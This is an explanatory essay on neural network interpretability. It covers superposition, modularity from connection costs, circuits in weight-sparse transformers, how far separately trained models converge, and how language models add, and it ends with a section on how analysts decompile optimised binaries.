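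### Five features in two numbers

Superposition is the storage of more features than a network has neurons, by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced it in networks small enough to understand completely. In one of these, the input x is a list of five features. Each is usually absent (0) and otherwise has a strength between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into two numbers, h, and then reconstruct it:

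h = Wx, x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Each feature i has a column Wᵢ in W, which one can draw as an arrow in a plane. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged, so the network uses the same arrows to store features and to read them back. Training minimises

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

If only feature j is present, at full strength, the network reconstructs feature i as max(0, Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bᵢ). For arrows of length 1, the overlap Wᵢ·Wⱼ is the cosine of the angle between them. Arrows at right angles have an overlap of 0, so their features don't interfere, but at most two arrows in a plane can all be at right angles to each other. Five arrows pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon are 72° or 144° apart, with overlaps of 0.31 and −0.81. The maximum turns the negative overlaps into zeros, so a feature that occurs alone causes a faint false signal in its two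 neighbours and none in the other two.

This table gives the total squared error for three arrangements, assuming equally important features at full strength, arrows of length 1 and b = 0:

| Arrangement | One feature present, without the maximum | One feature present, with the maximum | All five present, with the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at right angles, three dropped | 0.60 | 0.60 | 3 |
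| Four in two opposite pairs, one dropped | 1.00 | 0.20 | 5 |
| Five in a pentagon | 1.50 | 0.19 | 5 |

Crowding helps only if the network can cut off negative signals and the features rarely occur together. When all the features were always present, the trained networks kept only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, they stored four in opposite pairs, and at 90 per cent they stored all five in a pentagon. They also learned slightly negative values of b, which weakened the false signals.

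The pentagon is efficient, but neither stored number can be interpreted on its own. If the first arrow points along the first axis, the first number is 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 or 0.31, depending on which of the five features is present. A reading of 0.31 could mean the second feature, the fifth, or a weak version of the first. Together, the two numbers identify a feature that is present alone, but combinations of features can still cause mistakes. If features 1 and 3 are both present at full strength and b = 0, the network outputs 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for feature 2, which is absent. When each feature is absent 90 per cent of the time, two or more occur together in only about 8 per cent of inputs, so such mistakes add little to the loss.

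Elhage and colleagues suggest that superposition is why many neurons in real networks respond to several unrelated things, even in layers that apply the maximum to each neuron separately. If there are more features than neurons, not every feature can have its own neuron. Features can also be packed much more densely than in a plane, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

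The small network is still interpretable as a whole, because "five features at the corners of a pentagon" is a short description that predicts its outputs, including its mistakes. In larger versions with 400 features, the arrows formed pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra, several of which solve the Thomson problem, an old question about how mutually repelling charges spread out on a sphere. Elhage and colleagues warn that this neat geometry may be partly peculiar to their toy model. They also knew what the features were because they had made the data themselves, whereas an analyst of a language model has to discover both the features and their directions.

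Convergence was less reliable. Gradient descent did not easily move from one arrangement to another, so the researchers trained each two-number network several times and kept the result with the lowest loss. When one of the five features became about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution switched from a pentagon to two opposite pairs and dropped the rare feature. Weight decay, which helped replace memorised tables in modular addition, also changes how much superposition occurs in toy models, according to *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025).

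### A price on connections

Networks can also be penalised for their connections, much as a brain uses resources to grow and maintain nerve fibres. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) tested whether such a penalty would divide evolved networks into modules, which are clusters with many connections inside them and few between them.

Each network received eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side counted as objects, and the network had to tell whether there was an object on both sides. A network can do this by checking each side separately and combining the two answers, but the task doesn't require it. The researchers ran 50 trials that selected networks for correct answers alone, and another 50 that also favoured a smaller sum of squared connection lengths. In the second group, connection length affected selection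 only a quarter of the time. Each trial evolved a population of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations.

| Result | Correct answers only | With connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity score, Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Trials with a node that solves each side perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Median score on the task | 98% | 100% |

Q compares the number of connections inside the modules with the number expected in a random network with the same total number of connections. The penalty made the networks more modular and improved their performance, possibly because smaller networks have fewer numbers to adjust.

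To find out why modules did not evolve without a penalty on connections, Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at many combinations of modularity and penalty. They found perfect networks throughout the range, so selecting for correct answers alone did not favour modular networks. The perfect networks with the lowest penalty, however, were modular. As with three-by-three matrix multiplication, many structures do equally well until a second criterion separates them.

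Without selection for low connection cost, the networks did not become modular, even when the researchers made mutations that removed connections ten times as likely as mutations that added them. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) reported later simulations in which a connection cost also led modules to form a hierarchy. Without that cost, networks did not become hierarchical even when the task was hierarchical.

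Clune and colleagues write that modular networks are easier to understand, but they measured wiring and performance rather than people's understanding. An analyst who finds two clusters in a network also can't conclude that the task has two parts, because the connection cost increased modularity even on a task that needed information from all eight pixels at once. The increase was smaller than on the two-sided task.

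### Goals that keep changing

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found another way to produce modules. They evolved networks while repeatedly switching between goals that combined the same subproblems in different ways. With eight pixels, for example, the goal might alternate between finding an object on both sides and finding one on either side. A network with a separate part for each side only has to change how it combines their outputs, while a network without separate parts may need rewiring throughout. According to Clune and colleagues, the changing goals produced modular networks, while fixed goals produced non-modular ones that adapted more slowly.

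Clune and colleagues found that a connection cost with a fixed goal produced about as much modularity as changing goals did at their most effective, and that combining the two produced more than either alone. When the goals changed too slowly, they produced less modularity than the connection cost did.

The connection cost also made networks quicker to adapt, even though it did not reward adaptability. Clune and colleagues took networks that perfectly detected when objects were on both sides and changed the goal to detecting an object on either side. Networks evolved with a connection cost typically needed 3 generations to adapt, while the others needed 65. When the goals were switched in the opposite order, the figures were 12 and about 220.

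These results support the idea that the bred skull network was orderly partly because Picbreeder's users kept changing their aims. Thompson's tone circuit evolved under neither pressure, since its task never changed and its score did not take wiring into account.

### Transformers with most weights held at zero

Evolved networks with eight inputs are much simpler than language models, but *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) applies a similar limit to transformers. The researchers trained models to predict Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They tightened this limit gradually, typically over the first half of training, until the sparsest models kept only about one weight in 1,000. A weight set to zero could return if a later step made it large enough. The researchers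 also set three quarters of the activations to zero at many points in the network.

They fixed the number of nonzero weights, so they could add neurons without adding connections. The pentagon network, by contrast, had too few neurons for its features. When neurons are plentiful and connections are scarce, a network gains less by spreading a concept over many neurons.

To see how the models worked, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In another, the model has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

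For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the network that could do it. The parts they could remove, called nodes, were single neurons or single entries in the lists of numbers that layers read and write. They gave every node an on–off switch and trained the switches to keep the task loss low with as few nodes as possible. A switched-off node stayed at its average activation over the training data, so it carried no information about the current input. The nodes left on, and the nonzero weights between them, formed the circuit.

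On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those the same procedure found in a dense model (one without the limit on weights) that predicted code equally well. Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, switching off only the circuit's nodes, and performance on the task collapsed.

### How one model closes a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer computes two numbers at the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it detects a quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.

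In the second step, an attention head compares a query at the current position with keys at earlier positions, then copies values from the positions that match best. The quote detector supplies the key and the quote type supplies the value, so at the end of the string the head finds the opening mark and copies its type. The model predicts a double mark if the value is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

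A programmer might do much the same by saving the opening mark in a variable and reusing it at the end. The circuit is interpretable and familiar, and it is reasonably easy to separate from the rest of the model because its four main components have only 41 connections in total, including the 9 in the circuit.

The model counts brackets in a less conventional way to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over all the preceding text, and uses a second attention head to check whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The usual program adds one to a counter at each opening bracket and subtracts one at each closing bracket.

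This method should fail on long lists, because two opening brackets among 20 symbols give the same average, 0.1, as one among 10. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit, and the full model did close long nested lists with too few brackets. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list.

The correct predictions are strong evidence that the researchers understood the circuit. An analyst who saw the bracket detectors and assumed the model used the textbook counter would have wrongly expected it to handle long lists.

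Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. The bracket circuit's main components have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers think the circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested individual weights without first choosing a task. They set one weight to zero, found where in the text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this recovered at least 75 per cent of the lost performance and restoring the weight only where the rule did not apply recovered no more than 25 per cent. To rule out vague descriptions, they rejected any rule that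 applied to more than half of the text.

About 15 per cent of the sampled nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models passed reliably on text not used to write the rules. The figure was 9.6 per cent for a sparse model trained on simple stories and 1.5 per cent for a dense model with the same architecture. Sparsity clearly helped, but most of the remaining weights had no reliable short rule. The test also covers only when a weight matters, so a weight can pass without anyone knowing what it contributes to the computation.

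### Was the readability bought?

For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of a model's weights to zero makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights does better on both, but Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge in their 2026 survey. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability.

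A sceptic can therefore object that these networks are readable because the researchers forced them to be sparse, not because they are efficient. Ordinary training is free to set weights to zero, but it doesn't find these sparse circuits, and forcing it to do so is very inefficient. This result comes close to counting against the view that efficient programs will be familiar. The objection is weaker for Clune and colleagues' networks, which performed better when connections were penalised, but their task had two halves that suited separate modules.

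Whether a network is efficient also depends on the hardware. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the units built for this do about 989 trillion operations a second, while the more flexible units that can skip scattered zeros do about 60 trillion. A graphics processor can therefore handle many connections quickly, whereas in a brain each one takes up space and energy. New hardware could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues don't expect it to close, because a chip that can connect any number to any other needs extra room for wiring.

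Gao and colleagues accept that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones, but argue that studying them may still show how dense models work. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that an ordinary network noisily imitates a larger, sparser one. Gao and colleagues similarly think it plausible that sparse and dense transformers share recurring circuit patterns. If so, the extra computation that sparse models require would give researchers a clearer view of structure that ordinary training also produces.

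The first of their three pieces of evidence is that dense models of similar ability also fail on long nested lists, as the sparse circuit predicts. This is suggestive, but other methods that rely on averaging could fail in the same way. The second is that sparse and dense models have trouble predicting largely the same words and symbols, with about as much agreement as two dense models that started from different random weights. That comparison uses only the models' predictions, and some code is probably hard to predict by any method.

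In the third experiment, Gao and colleagues compared the internals of a sparse model and a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside the existing dense model, with "bridges" that translated each model's activations into the other's. They then changed the sparse model's representation of the quote type from double to single and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to the representation of whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

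This is better evidence than the other two because it shows that the dense model also represents the quote type in a form that researchers can find and change. But the researchers had trained the sparse model to match the dense one, so the two did not converge independently. The dense model could also use the quote type differently from the sparse one, since the researchers changed the stored quote type without tracing the steps that followed.

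## Language models trained separately

Gao and colleagues' sparse and dense models both represented the type of quotation mark in a form the researchers could change, but the researchers had trained one model to match the other. Models trained separately are a better test of convergence, though they can agree at one level of description and differ at another.

### Matching single neurons

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared individual neurons across five versions of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The five versions had the same architecture and training text but different random starting weights. The researchers ran them all on the same 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and recorded every neuron's activations. For each neuron in one model, they looked for the neuron in each other model whose activations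 correlated most closely with its own.

With tens of thousands of candidates, the best correlation can be fairly high even when nothing really matches. As a baseline, Gurnee and colleagues mixed the neurons in each layer of the other model with an approximately random rotation. This preserves nearly all the information in the layer but spreads it over different combinations of neurons. The excess correlation of neuron i is

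ϱᵢ = average over the other models of [max ρ(i, j) − max ρ(i, j′)]

where ρ is the correlation, j runs over the other model's neurons and j′ over the mixed versions. If a neuron's best match is 0.80 and its best mixed match is 0.25, for example, its excess correlation is 0.55. The researchers called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they acknowledge that no threshold has a principled basis.

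In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3 per cent, passed the test for being shared between models. The figure was 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 small and 1.3 per cent in Pythia-160M, a model from another family. These neurons usually had clear interpretations. One responded when the previous token contained a comma, another responded to medical text, and a third made the model less likely to predict a number between 1700 and 2050, the range in which most years fall. Very few neurons were shared, even though Gurnee and colleagues had chosen models that differed as little as possible.

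In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (August 2025), Nandan, Chou and colleagues followed five GPT-2 small models through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7 per cent after 100,000 training steps to 5.7 per cent after 300,000, three quarters of the way through. The share depends heavily on the threshold for counting a neuron as universal. At 300,000 steps, it was 11.3 per cent with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4 per cent with a threshold of 0.6. Over 80 per cent of the neurons that were universal at one stage remained universal at the next, and over 90 per cent did in the last two layers.

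Nandan and colleagues also removed neurons by setting their outputs to zero. Removing all the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while removing all the others had little effect. Taken literally, this would mean that about 95 per cent of GPT-2 small's neurons hardly affect its predictions, which is surprising enough that someone should replicate it. The universal neurons in the first layer had by far the largest effect, so the result may not show much about those in deeper layers.

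The low share of matching neurons doesn't rule out convergence at other levels. If superposition spreads each feature over many neurons, two models could have the same features without any matching neurons.

### The same features after a rotation

Researchers often look for such features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes how strongly each entry is present, and its decoder adds up the entries' directions in those proportions to rebuild the activations. If two models stored the same features in the same directions, an autoencoder trained on one should work on the other.

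In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (May 2026), McCann tried this with nine Pythia models of about 70 million parameters, which differed in their random starting weights. An autoencoder trained on one model's residual stream failed on the others. In most layers, its reconstructions were worse than using the average activation every time.

McCann then ran both models on one batch of text and found the rotation that best aligned their activations:

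R = the rotation O that minimises ‖A₂O − A₁‖

Here, matching rows of A₁ and A₂ hold the two models' activations at the same point in the text. After R had transformed the second model's activations, the first model's autoencoder accounted for 85 to 99 per cent of their variation.

This result is plausible because the residual stream is rotationally symmetric, so the random starting weights can determine which directions a model uses. The fitted rotations also looked random. Their average distance from no rotation was 31.99, close to the √(2 × 512) = 32 expected for random rotations in 512 dimensions.

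The two models' features match only partly, even after a rotation. If they matched fully, each dictionary entry would be active at the same points in the text in both models. The average correlation between these activity patterns was below 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 afterwards, depending on the layer. Only 15 to 51 per cent of features had a correlation above 0.5 after rotation.

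When each of McCann's models had its own autoencoder, at least 99 per cent of the dictionary directions in the middle layers had a close match in another model before any rotation, with a cosine above 0.5. For unrelated directions in 512 dimensions, the cosine typically differs from zero by only about 0.04, so random rotations should have destroyed almost all these matches. McCann argues that the decoders align while the encoders read from rotated axes, but rotating the residual stream should rotate both. The autoencoders may have started from the same random weights and stayed close to them. Whatever the cause, matching decoder directions seem to be poor evidence that two models share features.

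Comparing models is harder for tools that work directly with weights. McCann trained small transformers to track nested brackets and searched for the reordering of neurons, rescaling and rotation that made their weights most alike. Although the models shared identical input and output weights, the largest remaining mean squared error was between 0.26 and 0.30, against a limit of 0.001 that McCann had set in advance. McCann also measured how much removing each component harmed one model and used this to predict the harm in another. The predictions correlated with the actual effects at only 0.52 to 0.69.

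Layers in separately trained models can produce similar activations even when no known symmetry makes their weights equal. An analyst may therefore be able to reuse one model's dictionary of features on another after a rotation, but can't rely on a map of the first model's weights. McCann has not tested whether this holds for models with billions of parameters.

### A shared direction for singular and plural

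Instead of matching every feature, one can look for the part of a model's activations that a particular task needs. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, calls this an algorithmic core. A core is a small set of directions within a layer, and the method for finding one has three steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts and record the layer's activations, H, after subtracting their average.
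2. Calculate how the model's score on the task would respond to a small change in each activation. These rates of change form a second table, J.
3. Use a standard matrix factorisation of HJᵀ to find the directions that both vary between prompts and affect the score, and keep the strongest.

The third step excludes directions that vary with the topic of the text but don't affect the answer, as well as directions that could change the answer but never vary. A core is sufficient if the model can still do the task when everything else in the layer is removed, and necessary if removing the core reduces performance to about chance.

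Schiffman first compared three small, separately trained transformers that predicted sequences of four symbols, where the probability of each symbol depended only on the one before. The models' weights were almost unrelated. Each model had a three-dimensional core within its 64-dimensional activations, and these cores were almost perpendicular to one another. But after a linear change of coordinates, their contents matched with a correlation of about 0.99. The rule for moving from one symbol to the next inside each core also closely matched the process that generated the data.

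The larger test used six language models: three sizes of GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. The biggest has 32 billion parameters, over 200 times as many as the smallest. The task was to choose a singular or plural verb, and the score was

f = (ℓ_are + ℓ_were) − (ℓ_is + ℓ_was)

where each ℓ is the model's raw score for that word. In every model, Schiffman found that the core in one of the later layers was a single direction. The table gives the probability that a plural prompt gets a higher f than a singular one, so 0.5 is chance:

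| Change to the layer | Result across the six models |
|---|---|
| Keep only the core | 0.91 or higher |
| Remove the core | 0.25 or lower |
| Reverse the core | 0.10 or lower |

Removing the core lowered performance below chance, so the remaining activations tended to favour the wrong verb. After "The key next to the cabinets", reversing the core reduced the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised the probability of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. When Schiffman changed the core throughout a longer text, GPT-2 medium wrote that all men "is created equal". Llama also mixed up "has" and "have", a pair the score had not included, so the direction seems to represent grammatical number in general.

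Prompts also fell in similar places along this direction in different models, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 between sizes of GPT-2 and 0.62 to 0.94 between model families. This is good evidence that the models converged on a familiar variable, the grammatical distinction between singular and plural.

The similarity in how the models store the answer is weaker evidence that they share an algorithm. The hard part of the task is working out which noun is the subject, and models could do that in different ways before storing the answer in the same form. Any model that chooses its verbs correctly must also distinguish singular from plural by the time it makes a prediction. Schiffman notes that this requirement didn't guarantee that one direction would be necessary, but the choice of a single score made a simple result more likely.

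A task with more steps provides better evidence. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to detect that John appears twice and predict Mary. Schiffman needed two cores in each model for this task, one at the repeated name and one at the final word. A linear rule described how a change in the first core affected the second. When Schiffman fitted the rule to one model and translated it into another model's coordinates, it predicted on average 60 per cent of the change in the second core, compared with 77 per cent for each model's own rule. The six models therefore resemble each other to some extent in how one step leads to the next, as well as in what they store.

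Schiffman also found that more training can make a core harder to interpret. In networks trained on addition modulo 53, the core had about 15 dimensions soon after the networks began to generalise. With continued weight decay, it grew to about 50 as the networks spread the same computation over nearly all 26 possible frequencies. When Schiffman turned weight decay off after generalisation, the core stayed compact.

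### Testing for a shared algorithm without describing it

All these comparisons require researchers to decide what to look for. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a test of whether two models use the same algorithm, a relation they call interpretive equivalence. The test doesn't require anyone to say what the algorithm is. Two algorithms count as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

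Nobody can list every such model, so Sun and Toneva generate a sample. They find the components that a model doesn't need for the task and alter or remove them, which produces variants that should still use the same algorithm. In each round, they take two variants of model A and ask whether these are closer to each other than one of them is to model B. They then ask the same question with A and B exchanged. Closeness depends on how well a linear transformation can turn one model's activations into the other's. If the answer is yes s times in n rounds, the score, which they call congruity, is

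1 − |s/n − 1|

If A and B use the same algorithm, their variants should be hard to tell apart, and about half the answers should be yes. Each round has two questions, so s/n and the congruity are then both about 1. If variants are always closer to others of the same model, every answer is yes, so s/n is 2 and the congruity is 0.

To check the method, Sun and Toneva built transformers that used six known algorithms to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sorted the list and compared it with the expected result, while two counted numbers to find duplicates. They generated 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The score can therefore also reflect partial similarity, which is useful given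 Blass and colleagues' argument that there is no correct way to decide where one algorithm ends and another begins.

Sun and Toneva then tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. This matched other researchers' earlier finding that the two families used different circuits for the task. A few pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva don't know why.

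The low score between families could be reconciled with Schiffman's finding of shared cores on almost the same task. Schiffman's six models did not include Pythia. The two methods also describe models at different levels, and circuits that differ in many steps could still pass similar information from the repeated name to the end of the sentence.

If the test is reliable, an analyst could study Pythia-160M and apply the explanation to Pythia-2.8B, which is more than 15 times as large. However, to use Sun and Toneva's method, the analyst still needs to know which components the model doesn't use for a task, and in these experiments that knowledge came from the earlier circuit studies. A high score also doesn't show whether the shared algorithm is familiar.

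### How language models add

Addition is a good test of whether models use familiar algorithms, because everyone knows at least one algorithm for it. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that language models use a version of the clock method from modular addition. Ordinary addition doesn't wrap round, so the models represent numbers on a helix, the shape of a spring, which captures a number's size as well as its position on a circle.

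To add 37 and 48, for example, a model could place numbers on a circle in steps of 36°, so that positions repeat every ten numbers. The angles for 37 and 48 are 252° and 288°, which add up to 540°. Subtracting a full turn leaves 180°, the position of 5, so the sum ends in 5. If the position along the helix puts the sum in the eighties, it must be 85.

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that, in the model they studied most closely, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum and later layers turn it into an answer. At some layers, a helix with nine parameters fitted the activations better than a general-purpose summary with 27 dimensions. They found the helix for the sum in three models and regard it as compelling evidence that all three use the clock method. The helix shows how a model represents the answer, but it is weaker evidence of how the model computes it, since the clock and pizza networks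 both had circular representations and used them differently.

Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm. On this account, many neurons each respond to a simple pattern and raise the scores of the answers that fit it, and the right answer scores highest because it fits the most patterns. For instance, one neuron in layer 30 mainly promotes the answers "5", "005" and "05", and the researchers classify it partly as a detector of results from 4 to 6.

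Both accounts can describe the same neuron. A neuron that follows a wave with a period of ten responds most to sums with particular last digits, so it looks like a rule about last digits. If the period is very long, the neuron looks like a rule about a range of results. McCracken and colleagues similarly described the neurons in modular addition networks as detectors of approximate groups of numbers.

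The two accounts conflict on whether the model has a general method. If the neurons follow a few waves, a short formula should predict how each one responds, including those nobody has examined. No such formula exists if the neurons are a miscellaneous collection, and the model's accuracy on a sum should then vary with how many patterns happen to cover it.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) provides some evidence for waves. It identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of a Llama model, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in that layer, as important for addition. Removing them reduced accuracy from 95 to 24 per cent. Removing all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86 per cent, and most of the new errors were on sums of two large numbers. The 28 neurons could be grouped by period, and each group contributed to a wave of its period in the model's activations.

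So the heuristics in this layer are few and well organised. The neurons that Nikankin and colleagues describe may belong to a later stage, in which the model converts a representation of the sum into an answer. Other models may work differently. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) mentions research that found separate groups of neurons for each decimal digit, and components that carry digits to the next column, as in the method children learn at school. The evidence favours a general wave-based method for at least part of the computation, but doesn't show that the whole computation uses the clock method.

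The 28 neurons also include nearly all the neurons that the Llama model needs to answer questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, the model apparently adds 8 and 6 in the ordinary way and then converts 14 to February. A network trained only on months might well learn waves that repeat every 12 steps, just as the modular addition networks learned waves that fit their modulus. An analyst who had studied the modular addition networks might therefore look for a method that the language model doesn't use.

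### What number representations owe to the training text

Language models represent numbers in very similar ways. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) compares the number embeddings of models from several families and finds that they all have the same 63 strongest frequencies. Some of this apparently very strong convergence comes from the models' training text.

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and in much older systems that only assign a list of numbers to each word. They then counted how often each number from 0 to 999 appears in a collection of web text. These counts have the same periods, presumably because people often write round numbers.

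To see whether the waves were useful, Fu and colleagues tested whether a simple linear classifier could work out a number's remainder from its embedding. A score of 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. They trained three kinds of language model, each with about 300 million parameters, on the same text:

| System | Waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 | Remainder after dividing by 2 | Remainder after dividing by 10 |
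|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network | Yes | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | Yes | About 0 | About 0 |
| Frequency of each number in the text | Yes | About 0 | About 0 |

The LSTM had a stronger wave of period 10 than the transformer. A strong wave means that the average embedding of numbers ending in 3, for example, differs from the average for numbers ending in 4. But Fu and colleagues proved that, however strong the wave is, the embeddings within each group can vary so much that the groups overlap and no linear classifier can separate them.

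They also trained transformers on text in which they replaced every number with a random one, without changing how often each number appeared overall. The waves remained, but the classifier's score fell to chance. The waves alone are therefore poor evidence that models have converged on a way to do arithmetic. This criticism doesn't apply to Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition, because they tested it by replacing neurons with wave formulas.

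The structure that does help with remainders appeared only with some combinations of text, architecture and training method. The LSTM developed it only when the researchers added connections that let information skip layers. It appeared in models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters. This is better evidence of convergence, because two quite different architectures developed a usable structure and a third, trained on the same text, did not.

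### Does similarity rise with scale?

The Platonic representation hypothesis predicts that models will become more alike as they become more capable. Individual neurons show no sign of this. GPT-2 medium had a lower share of universal neurons than GPT-2 small, though Pythia-160M, which is about the same size as GPT-2 small, also had a low share.

Whether whole representations converge depends on how researchers measure similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) identifies two ways in which size can raise the similarity scores of unrelated models. Some measures give higher scores by chance when layers are wider. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer models provide 144 pairs and two 48-layer models provide 2,304, so the best match tends to be higher for the deeper models even if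 nothing else changes. The paper finds that correcting for both effects removes most of the apparent convergence across whole datasets, but models still agree on which inputs are each other's closest neighbours.

In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues replied in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that such comparisons combine two questions: whether models agree on which inputs are related, and whether they agree on how far apart those inputs are. In their tests of vision and language models, agreement about relations remained after correction, both among neighbours and across the whole dataset. When they required closer agreement about distances, similarity fell and the trend with capability flattened. Barez and colleagues also describe evidence from similarity measures as fragile.

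Even a real rise in similarity might not be due to scale. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, observe that shared phenomena have become more common as the field has scaled up and converged on best practices. Newer models tend to be larger, but their developers also use similar architectures, training methods and web text. Two models from different companies are therefore not fully independent trials. The flang and ifx compilers had a similar problem, since both used LLVM.

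To separate these causes, researchers would have to change one at a time, as Fu and colleagues did with number embeddings. They would also need to know how much models differ when only the random starting weights change. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four small models that differ only in this way by mapping how they respond to different tokens. The four maps have the same overall layout, including a protruding region that the researchers call the spacing fin. But as this region developed, some tokens broke away from the main body in only two of the models, and the researchers don't know why.

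## How analysts read optimised binaries

Reverse engineers who study malware or look for security flaws in commercial software often have only the binary. They have long kept catalogues of the patterns they find in compiled code, so their experience is a good test of whether recognising a structure helps an analyst. Optimisation makes their work harder by removing traces of the source code, such as the boundaries between routines, but it also helps them because it follows fixed rules, which produce the same patterns in many programs.

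### Looking up known code

Much of the code in a typical binary comes from standard libraries, and analysis tools identify it with signatures. A signature records the bytes in a compiled library function, with gaps for bytes that differ between programs, such as memory addresses. If an unknown function matches the signature, the tool gives it the library function's name, and the analyst can skip it.

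Signatures are precise, but they can stop matching when another compiler or optimisation level changes a function's bytes. Inlining is worse, because a copy in the middle of another function has no beginning or end of its own to match. *When Compiler Optimizations Meet Symbolic Execution* describes the same problem in symbolic execution tools, which explore a program's possible paths by replacing its inputs with unknowns. These tools save time by using summaries of library functions, but they can't use a summary once the compiler has inlined the function.

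Constants are more reliable clues because they come from the algorithm, whichever compiler translated it. For example, MD5, which computes a short fingerprint of a file, starts from four fixed numbers, the first being 0x67452301. But SHA-1, another fingerprinting algorithm, starts from the same four numbers and a fifth, so an analyst who stops at the first match could name the wrong algorithm.

Optimisation can also make a constant harder to recognise. The encryption method TEA repeatedly adds 0x9E3779B9 to a running total. In 32-bit arithmetic, subtracting 0x61C88647 has the same effect, because the two numbers add up to 2³². A compiler can use either, so a catalogue of constants should list both.

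### From machine code to readable code

A decompiler translates machine code into something like C. Among other things, it has rules that turn a compiler's idioms back into the operations they stand for. Here is a short function for an x86 processor:

```
mov   eax, edi
mov   ecx, 0xCCCCCCCD
imul  rcx, rax
shr   rcx, 35
lea   eax, [rcx+rcx*4]
add   eax, eax
sub   edi, eax
lea   eax, [rdi+48]
ret
```

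The code takes its input, x, from edi and puts the result in eax. The registers eax, ecx and edi are the lower halves of the 64-bit registers rax, rcx and rdi.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH*, describe the steps that most decompilers follow. After splitting the bytes into instructions, the decompiler translates them into an intermediate representation that makes every effect explicit. For this function, the result would be roughly:

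```
t1 = x * 3435973837
t2 = t1 >> 35
t3 = t2 + t2 * 4
t4 = t3 + t3
return x - t4 + 48
```

Substituting each line into the next gives

x − 10 × ((x × 3435973837) >> 35) + 48

The multiplication and shift look like the idiom for division by a constant. To find the divisor, the decompiler can divide 2³⁵ by 3,435,973,837, which gives almost exactly 10. Granlund and Montgomery's rule then confirms that the idiom equals x / 10 for every 32-bit x. Another rule replaces x − 10 × (x / 10) with the remainder, which C writes as `x % 10`. The whole function becomes

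```
return x % 10 + 48;
```

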